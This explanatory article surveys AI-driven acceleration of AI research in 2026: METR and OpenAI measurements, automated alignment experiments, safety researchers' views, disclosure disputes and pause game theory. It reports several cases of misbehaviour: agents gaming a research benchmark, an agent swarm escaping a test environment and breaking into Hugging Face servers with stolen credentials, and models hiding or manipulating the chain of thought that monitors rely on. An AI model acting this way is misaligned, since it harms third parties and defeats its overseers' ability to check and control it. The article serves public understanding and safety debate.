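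*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside assessment of the speedup by METR. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Anthropic's own "not yet twice," although the two measure slightly different things.

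The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

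Even if the figure of 1.9 were reliable, it would not settle the argument that began with Good, because a research team can double its speed once and then get no faster. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That is a much shorter period than the theorists had in mind, but METR's forecast is the first of this kind to draw on a company's internal records.

### OpenAI's intern

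OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first of its two targets, a research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition and did the measuring itself. Human direction can include a lot of help. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

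By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculated this by adding up the time its agents spent running and counting every eight hours as a workday. The ratio doesn't measure output, since eight hours spent on a hopeless idea count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious bug. Still, agent-workdays had been fewer than human workdays until June, so researchers had clearly changed how they worked.

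OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January it was mostly code. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. Some of the best evidence comes from everyday work habits. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support from other teams, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that it also had far more computing power than before.

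In November, a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only tasks given to agents, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research work, including work that nobody gave to an AI.

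Success rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This makes the trend hard to interpret, because the overall rate can rise as researchers learn which jobs to hand over. If a team split its requests evenly between those two kinds of work, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If it shifted to three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase it found.

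The researchers valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. In interviews, they also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. The Rundown AI reported that when the researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, they credited people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. A few months earlier, an Anthropic employee quoted in the June essay had described a simpler division of labor, in which people have the ideas and the models implement and test them.

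In its September report, OpenAI admits that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI with an aligned system, and that it can't assume safety work will keep up. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, the company paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. In an essay published at the same time as the report, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), but OpenAI kept its March 2028 target.

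## How safety researchers responded

Many AI researchers saw automated AI research as a danger before the companies published their measurements of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common worry was that it would speed up every other danger. Almost as many feared that AI would change faster than anyone could understand or regulate it.

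In interviews, staff at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path from coding agents to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles and to doubt explosive growth. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the labs, and that labs have a reason to impress investors. The interviews can't show how much of the difference comes from lab staff having better information and how much from who chooses to work at the labs.

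The researchers split over "red lines," limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster among them said the difficulty is that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Transparency was more popular. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favored it, although the results identify only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

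The sample is small and unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training program for AI safety researchers. Many participants were not safety specialists. Field alone drew up the themes, and Claude sorted the answers to the main questions. So the 20 out of 25 shouldn't be read as a poll of the field, and the reasons people gave are more useful than the counts.

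### Using the automation for alignment

In 2026 Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, helped Anthropic test that team's plan to hand alignment research to AI. The experiment, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, was a version of Superalignment's 2023 test, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

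$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers half the gap gets 70%.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over, each with a different vague suggestion about where to start. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

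Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The agents' best method did less well on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap on math problems but only 47% on coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that one of the top methods, when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

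In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

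Chen and colleagues also tried an approach closer to Superalignment's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training process. But the two models are very close in ability (156 and 158 on one index), so this is far from aligning a much smarter model. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better.

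According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, because people misjudge the work and let errors through. Chen and colleagues add that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but a fault that appears only after an AI has worked for days would take far longer to study.

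Errors could also build up from one generation to the next, as Anthropic warned in its June essay. In a hypothetical example, a fault affects one answer in 10,000 and becomes 50% more common each time a model builds its successor. It would affect about one answer in 170 after ten generations and one in three after twenty. Developers would probably notice long before then if they could still recognize the fault, but Anthropic worries that people would understand such faults less as they became more common.

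In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer objects to handing alignment research over to AI completely. Building the AI that takes over would be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right without its help. Conitzer still thinks some automated help is better than none.

### Measuring and disclosing

Other researchers want to track the automation and tell people outside the companies how far it has gone. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected that labs would keep models for internal use if they could do AI research, and governments can hardly respond to systems they don't know about.

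Frontier labs already have safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that call for more precautions when models reach certain thresholds of dangerous capability. Crossing a threshold changes how a company handles a model but doesn't necessarily stop its release. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. According to Kahn, early evidence of the model's hacking ability led OpenAI to tighten its internal security, but it still began rolling the model out.

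It is harder to set a threshold for self-improvement because the result depends on how progress is measured. A policy might require new precautions once AI had tripled a lab's research output. Anthropic would have passed that threshold in the first half of 2026 by lines of code (8 times as many) or by its staff's estimates (about 4 times as much output), but not by the company's August estimate that research was less than twice as fast.

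Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants governments to turn them into mandatory safety standards. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the standards.

Pachocki also explains why companies may soon see less of how their models reason. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. The newer models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

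Outside evaluators see only what a company and its staff show them. Anthropic had redacted much of METR's best evidence, and in the fall of 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of the company's agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

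OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (October 2, 2026). In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

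Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

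Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reasons to keep secrets even from an evaluator it has invited in. But employees who see colleagues fired after talking to an evaluator may say less to the next one. The three said they feared the firings had already discouraged open disagreement.

### Slowing down or stopping

Pachocki also wants AI companies to slow down. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and calls on governments to coordinate internationally.

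Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone, but it argues that this would mostly change which developer was ahead.

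An agreement would also have to specify when the pause ends. In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they were picturing very different outcomes.

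A 2024 statement from an international meeting in Beijing, quoted by Field and colleagues, proposes a simpler rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But approval can become a formality. Conitzer compares the person giving it to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labeled the defendant "high-risk." If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program, people may find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

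Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, no one gains by winning the race, and everyone should stop. In the book's takeover story, the AI's thoughts come to differ so much from human ones that safeguards meant to detect bad thoughts no longer work.

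The usual reply is that a rival will go ahead anyway, as Vinge and Good both said in the 1990s. Conitzer tests this argument with a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of $r$ to both players.

Suppose the damage adds up if both start. If the rival holds off, a player gets $1 - r$ by starting and 0 by holding off. If the rival starts, the player gets $1 - 2r$ by starting too and $-r$ by holding off. Starting changes the player's result by $1 - r$ in both cases, so a player who cares only about the payoff starts whenever $r$ is below 1. But if both start, each gets $1 - 2r$, which is negative when $r$ is above ½. When $r$ is between ½ and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both would prefer that neither did.

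Perhaps self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then add no risk, and each player would get $1 - r$ if both start. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| Risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, $r$ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Both start and gain |
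| Adds up, $r$ = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Both start and lose |
| Adds up, $r$ = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Neither starts |
| Doesn't add up, $r$ = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both start, or neither does |

Conitzer illustrates the last row with two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light one if the other didn't, because the risk is too high. But if one neighbor is already burning candles, the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable, so the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up both burning candles out of habit, if they had always lit tiny ones and one day the shop had only huge ones.

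What inspectors have to do depends on which game matches the real situation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two governments, in which each would gain most by secretly advancing while the other paused, so inspectors have to catch cheating. In the candle game, a player who cheats alone ends up worse off, so inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped.

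Conitzer gives both players the same $r$, but real competitors disagree about the danger. A player who believes $r$ is 0.25 will start in either version of the game, however worried the other is. Convincing the least worried developer that the risk is large may therefore matter as much as inspections.

### Doubting the explosion

Some researchers question how much self-improving AI would change, and how soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast society changes. AI may find promising drugs sooner, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoorisued an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute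 in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current tests show much about self-improvement. Most of the tests use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

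Anthropic answers that partial automation already compounds. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people can focus on choosing a direction, which is a few percent of the work, while Claude does the rest, so each researcher directs much more work than before.

However, if choosing a direction takes 5% of the original time and people don't get any faster at it, research can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but going further would require AI to do some of the choosing. Anthropic sees Claude's improving judgment as an early sign of this, but the rejected papers are evidence against it.

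The two sides agree more than they appear to. Anthropic also writes that more intelligence can't shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects or make elections happen sooner. They differ more on what this means for safety. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, but they may not delay an AI that acts without permission, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Kapoor and colleagues want society to prepare for such harms with a range of defenses, including alignment. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these.

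### From warning to building

Several people who warn about self-improving AI now work on it. Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people, and he wondered how to alert others. He now steers OpenAI's research toward self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. His best argument for training smarter models quickly is that the world needs them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, but the argument makes more sense if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway.

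Leike and his coauthors at Anthropic give a more practical reason for automating alignment research. They say they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, also moved to Anthropic in 2024 to focus on safety. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August of that year.

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after working at both companies. He wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."
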